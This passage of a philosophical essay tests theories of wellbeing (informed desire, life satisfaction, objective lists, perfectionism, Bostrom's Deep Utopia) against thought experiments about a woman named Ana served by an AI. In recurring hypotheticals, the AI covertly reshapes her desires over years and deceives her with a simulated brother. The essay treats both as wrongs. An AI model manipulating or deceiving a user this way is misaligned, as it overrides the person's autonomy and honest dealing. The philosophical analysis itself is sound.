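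Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter test from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which permits an AI to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences under consideration. Steering Ana fails, because it takes her from 0 to −20 by her original wants. Introducing her to the cello could pass if she lost nothing she already cared about. However, doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect the test would often recommend it in practice. Helping a contented smoker lose the desire for cigarettes could fail, because a life without cigarettes might be worse by the smoker's original preferences.

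## Wants and contentment that would survive full information

People often want things because they are mistaken about them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart because she doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. People can also fail to want something that would benefit them. Someone who has never tried pineapple may have no desire for it but love it once they taste it.

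For this reason, many desire theorists count only informed desires, which are what a person would want, or would want themselves to want, if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. This restriction might seem to fit the case of reshaped Ana, who has everything she now wants but perhaps wouldn't want it if she saw clearly what she had given up.

### Building the improved self

In *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) builds the full-information theory in stages, starting from the view that something is good for you if you want it. That view fails for someone who wants a powerful drug without knowing its long-term effects, so we add the facts about the drug. A wise choice may also depend on the alternatives, so we add facts about every other life open to the person. They might not be able to follow all these facts, so we imagine them as more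 intelligent. Even an intelligent person can't tell from a description how a film will affect them, so we let them experience each option. Finally, we remove their errors of reasoning.

Full information may make someone a very different person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose improved self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The improved self wants to tackle another theorem, but we learn little from that about what would be good for the labourer.

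Railton avoids this problem by treating the improved self as an adviser. His procedure has four steps:

1. Take the actual person, with the wants and tastes she has.
2. Give her full and vivid knowledge of herself, her circumstances and the lives open to her.
3. Remove any mistakes in her reasoning, including mistakes about how to get what she wants.
4. Ask what this improved person, thinking about the actual person's situation, would want the actual person to want.

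The labourer's adviser can now want theorems for himself and something else for the labourer.

The second step goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who suggested that what is good for someone is what they would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. Unlike Railton, Sidgwick doesn't ask what the informed person would want for somebody less informed.

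In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of wants that is more like a course of treatment. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. A want is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it wouldn't. Nobody may praise or reward the person during the process, use value-laden language or put them into a relaxed state, because these could change a want independently of the facts.

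A want can therefore pass Brandt's test just because it is hard to change. Brandt accepted that some wants learned early in life are too firmly fixed to shift, and that these count as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends would then also have a rational want to drink. He suggests that we could call a want rational only if knowing the facts would create or strengthen it, and treat wants that the facts don't affect as neither rational nor irrational.

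### Which Ana gets the information?

Informed Ana has already done most of what the procedure requires, because she knew her alternatives well when she chose the series and the bath. An informed-desire theorist has no objection to her evenings unless Ana would choose differently if she knew still more.

Reshaped Ana is harder to judge because we can give the information either to Ana as she was before the steering or to Ana as she is now. Her wants about her brother and the novel again have a strength of 10 each, and the 20 small wants that the AI meets have a strength of 2 each.

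| Who gets the information | What it does to her wants | Score of the reshaped life |
|---|---|---|
| Ana before the steering | She still wants her brother and the novel | −20 |
| Ana before the steering | She comes to want the small things instead | 40 |
| Ana after the steering | Her small wants survive and the old ones don't return | 40 |
| Ana after the steering | The old wants return and the small ones survive | 20 |
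| Ana after the steering | The old wants return and the small ones disappear | −20 |

If original Ana learns the facts and keeps her wants, we get the same −20 as under the earlier rule, which judged her life by those wants. But if she would want to play the cello once she knew what playing it was like, this method counts her discovering the cello at 40 as a benefit to her, which the earlier rule did not.

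If informed Ana also started out wanting her brother and the novel, then learning more led her to the series. So giving original Ana the facts might produce informed Ana, who would recommend the series. In that case the reshaped life scores 40, and the steering did Ana no harm. To say that reshaped Ana is worse off and informed Ana isn't, we have to suppose either that they were different to begin with or that the same facts can lead the same person to different choices. Shemmer's example of the second possibility is an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He thinks it could be unreasonable for the actual person to convert just because their informed self would like them to. If Ana's choice is of this kind, full information doesn't settle it.

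Suppose instead that we give the information to reshaped Ana. We remind her vividly of the summers with her brother, show her what finishing a novel would be like, and explain how the AI's warmth changed her. She might begin to miss him terribly. But if her small wants survive, she still scores 20, compared with 0 before the steering began. The steering would count as a loss only if the information weakened her small wants too, and it isn't clear why it would, since she already knows exactly what a bath and a new episode are like.

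An AI that had steered a person thoroughly enough could also ensure that her old wants never returned. The treatment Brandt uses to test wants can't involve warmth or reward, but if years of warmth have fixed a want so firmly that facts can't change it, the want counts as rational by his standard.

Railton's definition starts from the person as she is, which suggests that we should inform reshaped Ana. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* supports this choice with the principle that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for you. Only your feelings about a life while you are leading it count. Original Ana never led the life of puzzles, so on this principle her opinion of it doesn't matter. But if we always consult reshaped Ana, the AI shapes both the life and the person who evaluates it. That seems a good reason to consult original Ana,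 but the reason comes from concern for autonomy, not from the idea of full information.

### Can one adviser take in many lives?

The procedure also assumes that one person could know many different lives from the inside and then compare them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. In one of his examples, an adviser comparing all the first kisses you might have had would need to experience each as a first kiss, which she can do only once. If we made her forget each kiss before the next, she could not compare them at the end.

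The philosopher Connie Rosati made a similar argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change your tastes, but when you choose between a life spent attending closely to other people's feelings and one spent ignoring them, you also decide which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. You can fully appreciate either life only if you are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer one.

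Ana's case fits this description well. The adviser can know what closeness to Ana's brother is like only if she cares about him, and can know what the reshaped Ana's contentment is like only if she doesn't miss him.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that a fully informed adviser is hard to imagine, and that her argument applies only to full information. We could ask instead what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This weaker standard seems sensible, because people who have lived in two countries can often say which suited them better, even though they never experienced both at once. With this standard, though, some lives may be too different for the theory to rank.

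It is also unclear how to present the information and how much of it to give. David Velleman, replying to Brandt in 1988, argued that different vivid representations of the same facts may affect our desires differently. A photograph of Ana's brother, a home video and a written account of the same summer might each leave her wanting something different. If her AI presents the information, it may influence the result as much as it influenced her wants. Don Loeb pointed out in 1995 that if we include only the science of a person's own day, what is good for her will depend implausibly on when she lives. But if we include everything, she would need many lifetimes to learn it.

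### Why should Ana listen to her adviser?

Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, cites Velleman, Loeb, Rosati and others for the more general worry that the improved self might be so different from the actual person that its preferences are a poor guide to that person's good.

Rosati argues that whatever is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to feel the friends' discomfort to know about it, and may therefore want her to stop. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care about this advice. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants them to. Similarly, if reshaped Ana heard that her improved self wants her to ring her brother, she could answer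 that this improved self isn't really her.

Rosati is not sure how much this proves. As Shemmer reports, she allows that the adviser could have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for a better view. Rosati also objects that people's ideals about what sort of person to be can conflict with their current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by treating those ideals as part of a person's motives. On his approach, Ana might have no wish to write tonight but still hope to be someone who writes, and her adviser could appeal to that hope, but only if the AI has left it in place.

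Shemmer adds that the adviser needs some standard for deciding what to want for somebody else. If your improved self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for you, we would think he had a perverse desire to see you suffer, not that hard work is good for you. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent person is someone who wants to promote another person's wellbeing, and wellbeing is what the theory is supposed to define. Shemmer thinks Railton's theory avoids these problems if it is read as saying that the adviser may want for you only what it would be reasonable for you to accept. But he argues that this version no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by a person's good.

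Even if we solved all these problems and had an adviser with stable, authoritative wants, those wants could be for something trivial. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass on well-trimmed lawns. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, calls this the classic objection to theories based on rational desire. If the man would still want to count grass after learning all the facts and thinking as long as he liked, these theories imply that counting grass is good for him, a conclusion Rawls accepted.

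Informed Ana is a mild case of the same kind. Someone who thinks the grass-counter is wasting his life may think the same of Ana and her puzzles, and she already has the facts, so more information won't change what she wants. A defender of the theory can reply that we find the grass-counter hard to believe in. We may suspect that he has never really known friendship, although in the example he knows what he is missing. This reply weakens the objection based on the grass-counter, but it helps less with Ana, because many people who know friendship and hard work well would still choose a quiet evening with a series.

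### Is there a reason to inform wants at all?

Informed-desire theorists also have to explain why a person's wants should be corrected with information. The philosopher David Enoch pressed this question in 2005 with an example about a watch. We charge its battery because we want it to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, there would be nothing to correct. So if a person's wants make things good for her, it seems they can't need correcting either. Anyone who corrects them appears to believe that some things are good for her whatever she wants, which is what desire theorists deny.

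Sobel answers that the information is about what an option would be like, not whether it is good. He compares the procedure to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tasters cleanse their palates between flavours, are equally hungry each time, and try the flavours in varying order. These steps give them a more accurate impression of each flavour, and nobody has to know in advance which one they ought to prefer. Someone who wants a thing only because of a false picture of it wants it as she imagines it, not as it is. Sobel thinks this gives desire theorists a reason of their own to prefer informed wants, but he lists his earlier problem about first kisses among the serious criticisms that remain.

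This seems a good reply to Enoch, but it helps little against the AI's steering. Reshaped Ana has no false picture of her series, so in Sobel's sense she wants it for what it is. His argument supports showing her what life with her brother would be like, for the same reason we might offer someone their first taste of pineapple, but it doesn't support showing this to her earlier self instead.

Mark Murphy argued in 1999 that the best response to the problems with ideal information is to go back to actual wants. His theory then needs another way to explain mistakes like the woman's wish to marry her sweetheart. Sobel describes a suggestion by Donald Hubin that if getting something disappoints us, this is a sign that we never wanted it for its own sake. On this view, the woman wanted a happy marriage and was wrong about how to get one. Plain Ana made a similar mistake when she wanted to write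 a novel and asked for a finished one.

This explains many ordinary mistakes without appealing to an improved version of the person. But it doesn't identify a mistake in reshaped Ana's case, because her evenings don't disappoint her. She scores 40 if only her actual wants count.

### Asking Ana how her life is going

Perhaps we should ask Ana to judge her life as a whole instead of looking at her wants. According to life-satisfaction theories, wellbeing consists in a person's overall evaluation of how their life is going. Social scientists usually measure this by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives. Plant notes that the British Treasury, which now lets officials assess policies by their effects on wellbeing, uses this as its main measure. As he says, the surveys could be useful even if the theory is false.

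All four Anas might answer 9. If only the number counts, their lives are equally good, but there are reasons to distrust it. Raibley imagines citizens of a totalitarian state who are highly satisfied because they have boiled grass to eat and believe that people in other countries have even less. People's answers also change easily. They will probably rate their own lives higher just after thinking carefully about life in a poor, war-torn country, and lower after thinking about a rich Californian suburb. A manipulator who understood this could change a person's answer within hours without changing anything else in their life.

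Sumner therefore counts a person's verdict on their own life only if it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. A verdict isn't informed if the person would withdraw it on learning more. Which information matters is up to each person, so a husband's affair counts if his wife would care about it. A verdict isn't autonomous if the process that produced it denied the person a chance to reflect critically on that process and its results.

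Deceived Ana's 9 fails the first condition, because she would withdraw it if she learned that her brother was a simulation. Reshaped Ana's might pass, since she could hear everything about her past and still be satisfied. But it fails the second condition, because the AI changed her standards without her noticing, so she had no chance to think about what it was doing. Informed Ana's verdict passes both. Sumner can therefore explain why reshaped and informed Ana differ even though their evenings are identical.

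However, after rejecting reshaped Ana's 9, we still don't know what her score should be. A 0 would be strange, since she is comfortable and cheerful and has much of what she cares about.

It is also unclear whether Ana's verdict counts if the AI confesses. Suppose it explains everything it did, and Ana thinks about it for a month and says 9 again. She has now reflected, but using standards the AI gave her. If her new verdict counts, a manipulator only has to confess once the manipulation is complete. If it doesn't, we need to know how much of a person's outlook must be free of outside influence, since nobody's is entirely free. According to Plant, Sumner's answer is that people should form their verdicts in the "normal" way, without manipulation, which rules out the AI's influence but may not rule out a strict upbringing.

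Raibley thinks every subjective theory faces a version of this problem. In Parfit's addiction case, the drug makes a person crave the next dose. We can imagine a stronger drug that makes them value the next dose, or want a life organised around it. On any subjective theory, someone's life could go well if they had a reliable supply of a drug that produced whichever attitude the theory treats as decisive. Raibley accepts this about his own theory, on which people do well by steadily realising their values. Sumner's autonomy condition excludes a drug that someone slips into Ana's tea, but not one that she takes willingly after thinking it over.

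### Is a verdict on one's life a kind of desire?

Plant argues that life-satisfaction theories are really global desire theories, the kind that Parfit preferred. He can't see how anyone could judge their life as a whole without deciding how they want it to go and comparing their actual life with that. Both theories also make the person the authority on what is good for them.

The obvious objection is that satisfaction involves thinking that you have what you want, while a desire theory requires you to have it. Plant replies that each theory has a version based on belief and a version based on fact. Heathwood has defended a desire theory on which believing that you have what you want is enough, and Sumner's conditions make the facts matter to satisfaction.

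The two theories are close, but they may not be identical. The philosopher Dan Haybron points out that being satisfied with your life may only mean thinking it good enough. Plant notes that people can rate their lives on a scale rather than just pass or fail them. But Plain Ana could sincerely give her life a 9 and still want the life in which she wrote the book herself.

Plant's main objections don't depend on how we classify the theory. He asks you to imagine that yesterday you decided that only having studied some philosophy mattered. You have done that, so your life could not have been going better. Today you decide that only being King of England matters, which you are not, so your life could not be going worse. If your judgment settles how well your life is going, you went from the highest possible wellbeing to the lowest overnight, although only your opinion changed. In *Life satisfaction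 and its discontents*, which appears to be an earlier draft of the paper, Plant reports that he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well. He doesn't believe the theory, but he did this in case it is true, since it takes almost no effort.

Requiring a verdict to be sincere may stop people from changing their standards whenever they like, but people can sincerely hold standards they would love to be rid of. Plant describes a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't shake the belief that homosexuality is immoral, though he wishes he could. He sincerely judges that his life is going badly, and it seems wrong to treat that verdict as final. Sumner's conditions don't solve the problem either. A well-informed person whom nobody has manipulated could still decide that their life is going well because Paris is the capital of France.

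The King of England case is far-fetched because few of us could change our standards so completely in a day, but an AI could change them gradually over several years. Reshaped Ana's verdict may have risen from 5 to 9 while she drifted away from her brother and gave up her novel. Most of that rise would have come from a change in what she asked of her life.

Informed-desire theories are less vulnerable to this objection, because no new information can change the mind of someone who has all the facts and has thought them through. But Plant points out that what is good for you then depends on what a hypothetical person wants. If your informed self would want to go to the opera but you don't want to, it is hard to say whether going would be good for you. Plant concludes that we may have to accept that some things are good or bad for us whatever we think about them.

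His other objection is that many creatures can't judge their lives as a whole. Babies can't, and presumably dogs can't either. If wellbeing consists in such a judgement, setting fire to a dog doesn't make it worse off, which is absurd. Asking what the dog would say if it could judge its life doesn't avoid the problem, because an animal that could answer would be very different from the dog. Plant adds that we could just as well ask what Mount Everest would say.

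Reshaped Ana can judge her life, but she may never do so, because nothing in an evening of episodes and puzzles prompts her to. If only the judgments she actually makes count, the theory assigns her no level of wellbeing, even though she is enjoying herself. If we count the judgment she would make if asked, we have to decide what to tell her first, and her answer may depend on what we tell her.

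## Objective lists and perfectionism: which goods can be supplied on request

An objective-list theorist can judge reshaped Ana's life without asking her about it or adding up her satisfied desires. If friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, she lost something when she drifted away from her brother, even though she seldom thinks of him now. How much else she has lost depends on what belongs on the list and which of those things an AI can give her.

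### Four lists

Parfit meant his list only as an example. The legal philosopher John Finnis set out seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Fletcher proposes six, and so does Reichlin in *The Desirability of the Good* (2025).

| Philosopher | What is good for people |
|---|---|
| Parfit | Moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of true beauty |
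| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion |
| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
| Reichlin | Friendship and other affectionate relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, health |

The lists largely overlap, but their differences affect how they judge Ana's life. Only Fletcher includes pleasure. Reichlin doubts that it belongs, because it seldom satisfies people for long, so the 300 units a hedonist gives Ana for an evening may count for nothing on his list unless the pleasure comes from something that is on it. Fletcher leaves out knowledge. He suggests that when knowledge is good for someone, it is because they have reached a goal of inquiry or used their mind well, so listing knowledge too would count the same good twice.

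Critics complain that any such list is arbitrary, since nobody can say why some things are on it and others aren't. Fletcher answers that hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for us either, because every explanation stops somewhere. He also offers a test, in which we imagine two people whose lives contain the same goods in the same amounts, then add one more candidate to one of the lives. If the person with the addition seems better off, we have some evidence that the candidate belongs on the list.

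Reshaped and informed Ana are very nearly such a pair. They have the same evenings and the same pleasures, but only informed Ana chose them for herself. Fletcher says he hasn't yet tested whether autonomy belongs on his list, and anyone who thinks informed Ana is better off has some reason to add it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because we may be angry with the AI and mistake the wrong it did to reshaped Ana for a drop in her wellbeing.

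Reichlin wants a principle as well as a test. On his view, a good belongs on the list if it is desirable, which requires five things. First, most people want it most of the time. Second, most people who get it welcome it, even if they hadn't wanted it before. Third, the satisfaction lasts. Fourth, people can come to see that it has been benefiting them without their noticing. Fifth, they miss it badly when they lose it. Revenge doesn't qualify because its satisfaction is brief. Health meets the conditions even though healthy people rarely think about it, because they see its value as soon as they fall ill.

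Reshaped Ana doesn't miss her brother at all. Reichlin's conditions are about most people, so her case alone doesn't take friendship off the list. But if AI systems steered nearly everyone the way Ana's steered her, most people would neither want close friends nor miss them, and friendship would fail the conditions. Reichlin could reply that people's reactions are only evidence of what is good for them, so the steering would destroy the evidence without changing the value of friendship. Something other than the reactions must then make friendship good. Reichlin finds it in basic features of human nature, such as our being social animals, and this brings him close to perfectionism.

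### Perfectionism

Perfectionists hold that a life goes well by developing and exercising the capacities that belong to human nature. The view has its roots in Aristotle, and its fullest modern statement is Thomas Hurka's book *Perfectionism* (1993). According to von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success* (2024), a complete version has three parts:

1. A principle that it is good for human beings to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature.
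2. An account of which capacities are central.
3. An account of what counts as developing and exercising them.

Perfectionism should produce a list of goods and explain why each is on it. Hurka argues that the capacity to form beliefs by reasoning is essential to human beings, and that exercising it to a high degree means having many true and justified beliefs related in complex ways. So knowledge goes on the list. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, derives the value of achievement from two capacities, practical reason and the will. We use the first to make good plans and the second to keep going when they are hard to carry out. Shea and Kintz (2022), in *A Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism*, extend the approach to our physical, social and emotional powers, whose ends include health, friendship and beauty.

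Perfectionists can therefore object to the steering, which desire theorists struggled to do. The AI changed what reshaped Ana wants, but she could still write a novel and love her brother. She has stopped using these capacities, so her life has got worse by a standard that the AI hasn't altered.

Perfectionists have more trouble with deceived Ana. Von Kriegstein points out that someone who reasons perfectly well from misleading evidence can end up with a false belief. They lack knowledge, though they have exercised their reason as fully as someone luckier. Deceived Ana is in this position every Sunday. She listens to her brother, teases him and remembers what he told her last week, and she does all of this as well as plain Ana does. If only the exercise of capacities counts, the two women are about equally well off. A hedonist also ranks them equally, which is awkward for perfectionism because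 people often adopt it when hedonism seems too narrow.

Bradford and the philosopher George Sher reply that our capacities have goals, and that only exercising them successfully counts. Reason aims at truth, so Ana's reasoning about her brother has failed because she was deceived. Von Kriegstein doubts that this is enough. He imagines two equally strong candidates who apply to the University of Southern California in successive years. The first gets in, but the second does not, because the university has given an unusual number of places to rowers. Only the first has achieved her goal, but it is hard to believe that she exercised her capacities any more than the second did. He seems right, and a perfectionist who still wants to say success matters may have to add it as a separate good.

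Perfectionists also have difficulty explaining pleasure and pain. In *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, Fletcher observes that a toothache exercises our senses as much as a massage does, although only the massage is good for us. Bradford answers that nearly everyone aims to feel good, so a person in pain is failing at something they are trying to do. Fletcher objects that a creature might feel pain without having that aim.

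Perfectionists also have to explain why developing human nature is good at all. Bradford (2016), in *Problems for Perfectionism*, calls this the deep problem and argues that every theory of wellbeing faces some version of it. Von Kriegstein makes it harder to set aside by asking us to suppose that discriminating against outsiders is a central human capacity. Most of us would be more confident that exercising this capacity isn't good for anyone than that the perfectionist principle is true, so we would revise our account of human nature until it gave a list of goods we accepted. If so, the list supports perfectionism at least as much as perfectionism supports the list, and we can examine the goods on it without deciding which justifies the other.

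### What an AI can hand over

| Good | What Ana needs in order to have it | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | To enjoy something | Supply it directly |
| Knowledge | True and well-founded beliefs, with some grasp of how they fit together | Tell her things and teach her, but she has to understand them |
| Appreciation of beauty | Something beautiful, and attention to it | Supply it and train her taste, but she has to look or listen |
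| Achievement | To bring something about by her own difficult and competent effort | Teach her and set challenges; if it does the work, she has achieved nothing |
| Friendship and love | Someone she cares about who also cares about her | Bring people together, but it can't do the caring for them |
| Autonomy | To direct her own life, knowing the alternatives | Inform her; if it makes her choices, she loses autonomy |
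| Rational activity | To reason and plan well herself | Give her problems; if it does the thinking, she isn't engaged in the activity |

All four Anas have plenty of pleasure, but their knowledge differs more than one would guess from their granted requests. Deceived Ana falsely believes that she talks to her brother on Sundays, and many of her other false beliefs depend on this one, such as that he has forgiven her and that he liked her birthday present. If Hurka is right that knowledge is worth more when its parts are connected, then false beliefs are also worse when they are connected. A person who asks an AI fifty unrelated questions a day may have beliefs that are all true but unconnected, and she could recite them without understanding much.

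Beautiful things don't lose their value by being supplied on request. Reichlin notes that aesthetic satisfaction grows as people become expert in what they enjoy, and an AI could help them gain that expertise. So watching her series could be very good for the reshaped Ana, or worth almost nothing, depending on how good it is and how closely she attends to it, neither of which we can tell from "a new episode every evening".

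Friendship requires someone else to be friends with. An AI can get Ana and her brother talking, as it does in the plain version, without making their friendship any worse. But it can't give her a friendship with him by imitating him. The AI might conceivably be her friend itself, but that would depend on whether it cares about her, and a convincing imitation of her brother's voice is no evidence that it does.

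List theorists and perfectionists may disagree about parts of a friendship that Ana never sees. Suppose her brother defends her at a family dinner when she isn't there. The philosopher William Lauinger argues that a perfectionist can deny that this benefits her directly, because she has used none of her capacities. Reichlin thinks it does benefit her, because a brother who kept quiet would be disloyal and she would be wrong to think of him as a friend.

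A person can easily lose autonomy and rational activity by asking for too much. Ana can ask the AI which of two towns has the better schools and remain in charge of her life, but not if she asks it to decide where she lives and everything else. Informed Ana made her own choices, whereas Reshaped Ana chooses her puzzles every night from wants that the AI quietly arranged. A theorist who lists autonomy can therefore say that the steering itself made Reshaped Ana worse off. Parfit's list of bad things includes manipulation, so it has the same implication. It is harder to find a difference in wellbeing between the two on Fletcher's list, unless the steering somehow damaged Reshaped Ana's self-respect.

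### A difficult thing done competently

Achievement is the good that an obliging AI most obviously threatens. Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product, which needn't be valuable. Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay did nothing useful by standing on top of Everest, but getting there was a great achievement because it was so hard. If they had taken a helicopter to the summit, they would have achieved hardly anything.

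The process also has to be competent. Someone who works hard towards a goal with a thoroughly confused idea of what they are doing doesn't have an achievement. An achievement can still involve luck, though. The discovery of penicillin involved a good deal of luck, and we still give the discoverers credit.

On this account, plain Ana's novel is not her achievement, because writing the request was easy, though it may be a better book than she could have written.

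Ana may still be able to achieve things even when an AI can do everything better. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most people, but Bradford points out that it is one for a man with one arm, because it is hard for him. If difficulty depends on the person, the AI's ability to write a novel in a minute doesn't affect Ana's achievement. Dunkle, in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, holds instead that what counts is how hard others would have to work to compete. If those others include the AI, Ana's novel isn't difficult at all. But it seems more natural to compare her with other human novelists, much as we don't think less of a sprinter because cars are faster.

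Bradford's definition includes reshaped Ana's puzzles. They are "of the right difficulty", so she has to work at them, and she solves them competently. Reichlin adds that a goal must have a recognisable place in human life, which he thinks is true of stamp collecting but not of counting blades of grass. Puzzles would presumably pass. So reshaped Ana has a small achievement every evening. She lacks a large one, which would take years of effort and planning and might also produce something worth having. Bradford counts a valuable product as a further reason to value an achievement, though an achievement doesn't require one.

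Bradford argues that even if difficulty is good, we shouldn't make everything harder for ourselves, such as by washing all our clothes with a washboard. We usually have better things to do, including other achievements such as raising a family. She also thinks our hobbies show that difficulty is a less strange value than it sounds. People bake their own bread and brew their own beer in their free time, even when they could easily buy better.

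An AI can help with an achievement up to a point. If it teaches Ana how to build a plot and leaves her to do it, the book is still hers, and she has also learned to write. But if it rewrites each chapter after she has gone to bed, the finished book depends less and less on her competence. There is no sharp line between these kinds of help. Teaching also makes the work easier as she improves. Learning to drive is an achievement, but Bradford denies that an ordinary drive is one for somebody who already knows how. To keep achieving things, Ana will have to keep asking for harder tasks.

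### The same AI, asked for other things

Ana could do this and still fit the description of the satisfied life. She could ask the AI to teach her to write, to refuse to draft anything for her, and to introduce her to other people who are trying to finish a first novel. She could ask what was wrong with her arguments and which philosophers disagreed with her. The AI would grant all these requests, just as it grants requests for baths. After ten years she might have a finished book, several close friends and a good knowledge of literature, and she would do well on any of the four lists. To judge a satisfied life, an objective-list theorist has to know what the person asked for and what they did with it.

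The description also requires Ana to feel good throughout, which may be harder to combine with these goods. People can enjoy hard work, and a writer may be happy on most days while rewriting the same chapter for the fifth time. But Reichlin observes that friendship can involve sharing a friend's suffering. If Ana's brother fell seriously ill and she stayed cheerful, we would wonder how much she cared about him. If "feels good" means that her life is pleasant overall, with some sadness and frustration, she can have everything on the list. If it rules out every bad feeling, she can have a close friendship only as long as nothing goes badly wrong for her friend.

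She might also tire of the arrangement and ask the AI to finish chapter twelve. The AI can't grant both this request and her earlier one that it never draft anything for her, and the rule "grant every request" doesn't determine which it should follow.

### Goods that a person doesn't care about

Railton claims that a person's good must engage her, which leads to a common objection that objective-list theories alienate people from their own good. Under these theories, Ana's good depends on friendship and achievement, even though she cares only about her series.

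Fletcher answers that everything on his list already involves the person's attitudes. Nobody can have a friendship without feeling affection, or achieve a goal without aiming at it. If the AI forced the reshaped Ana to sit through a weekly call with a brother who bored her, she wouldn't have the good of friendship, and Fletcher wouldn't say she had benefited.

Reichlin thinks this answer is incomplete, because wanting a friend to be happy isn't the same as wanting to have friends. Fletcher's answer also doesn't cover the goods Ana lacks, which are the ones the complaint is about. He shows that she must care about any good she has, but his theory still implies that her life would be better with her brother in it, and she doesn't care about that at all.

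Reichlin answers that most reasonable people come to value a good on the list once they experience it, as shy people often do after somebody persuades them to make friends. That prediction is plausible for Ana, who was once fond of her brother and could be again. Reichlin accepts that a few people may never come to value a particular good, but insists that it would still be good for them. He allows them to give it a low priority or almost no place in their lives, because the list contains other goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a theory of wellbeing could be élitist and still be true.

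So the objection doesn't refute objective-list theories, but it limits what one can comfortably say about reshaped Ana. If she called her brother tonight, she would probably be glad of it within a few weeks, so telling her that she is missing something isn't alienating. But if the AI has changed her so deeply that time with him could never mean anything to her, it is much harder to believe that she would be better off with him.

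### A world that doesn't need anyone's effort

So far, Ana has been the only person with an AI like hers. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that everyone has one, and describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Losing our jobs would be the smaller part of this change. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom expects even self-improvement to become redundant, because tiny machines could exercise our bodies while we slept and an AI could edit our brains to give us new knowledge and skills.

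Theorists with different lists should disagree about how much a person gains from knowledge acquired without effort. Suppose Ana wakes up knowing Portuguese and the history of Brazil. If knowledge is good in itself, she has gained as much as someone who studied for five years. On Fletcher's list she has gained very little, since she reached no goal through her own efforts and used no intellectual virtue. She can enjoy Brazilian novels in either case.

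Bostrom offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, richness of experience, activities done for their own sake, artificial purpose, and social and cultural ties. Most correspond to items on the lists above. Pleasure would be plentiful, and people with enhanced minds could appreciate beauty and ideas that are beyond us now. Bostrom admits that someone might eventually use up what is interesting in Shakespeare, but he thinks a cup of tea on your 200th birthday, the 162,330th of your life by his count, may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier.

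Activities done for their own sake keep their value because the result was never the point. For people who want something to strive for, an AI could design tasks that fully use their abilities, which is what Bostrom means by artificial purpose. Social and cultural ties are the most interesting defence, because they include things nobody else can do for you. A present you made by hand expresses something that a better present from the AI wouldn't. If your grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfil that hope.

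Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of this gimmicky. To give people a way to make a difference, Bostrom suggests that one person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber then has someone to save, and the sad person has the satisfaction of providing a purpose. The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because we don't fully understand talent or training. If a computer could predict from your genes and training plan exactly how much you could lift in two years, the sport would only test who misses the fewest sessions. And if everyone had a robot body, the person with the most expensive one would win.

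This is a good objection to watching sport in utopia and to winning at it, but it is less convincing when applied to achievement. If the AI tells Ana that she will finish a marathon in four hours and twelve minutes, she still has to run it, and her legs will hurt as much as if she hadn't known. On Bradford's account, the prediction makes the run no less difficult or competent. The robot body is a more serious problem because it removes the difficulty.

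Hammerton's criticism bears more directly on wellbeing. Bostrom argues that immense pleasure and beauty could make up for a shortage of meaning, but he doesn't say how to weigh these goods, so we can't tell whether they would. The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, complains that Bostrom asks how people much like himself would want to live, when the inhabitants of such a world would probably have different values. Hanson notes that the book has little to offer someone who cares about honour or having countless descendants. The same could be said of the lists in the table, which all come from academic philosophers of the last fifty years.

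### Games

The philosopher Bernard Suits considered a similar world in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could carry it there, but she hits it with a club from far away because otherwise she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits argued that if machines met all our needs, games would be the only thing left for us to do.

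In *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka uses this definition to explain why playing games is good for people. The rules make the goal difficult to reach, and succeeding at something difficult is worthwhile. Players also accept the rules because those rules make the game what it is, so they choose a good activity for the feature that makes it good. The goal itself, such as getting a ball into a hole, is unimportant, so all the value lies in the playing.

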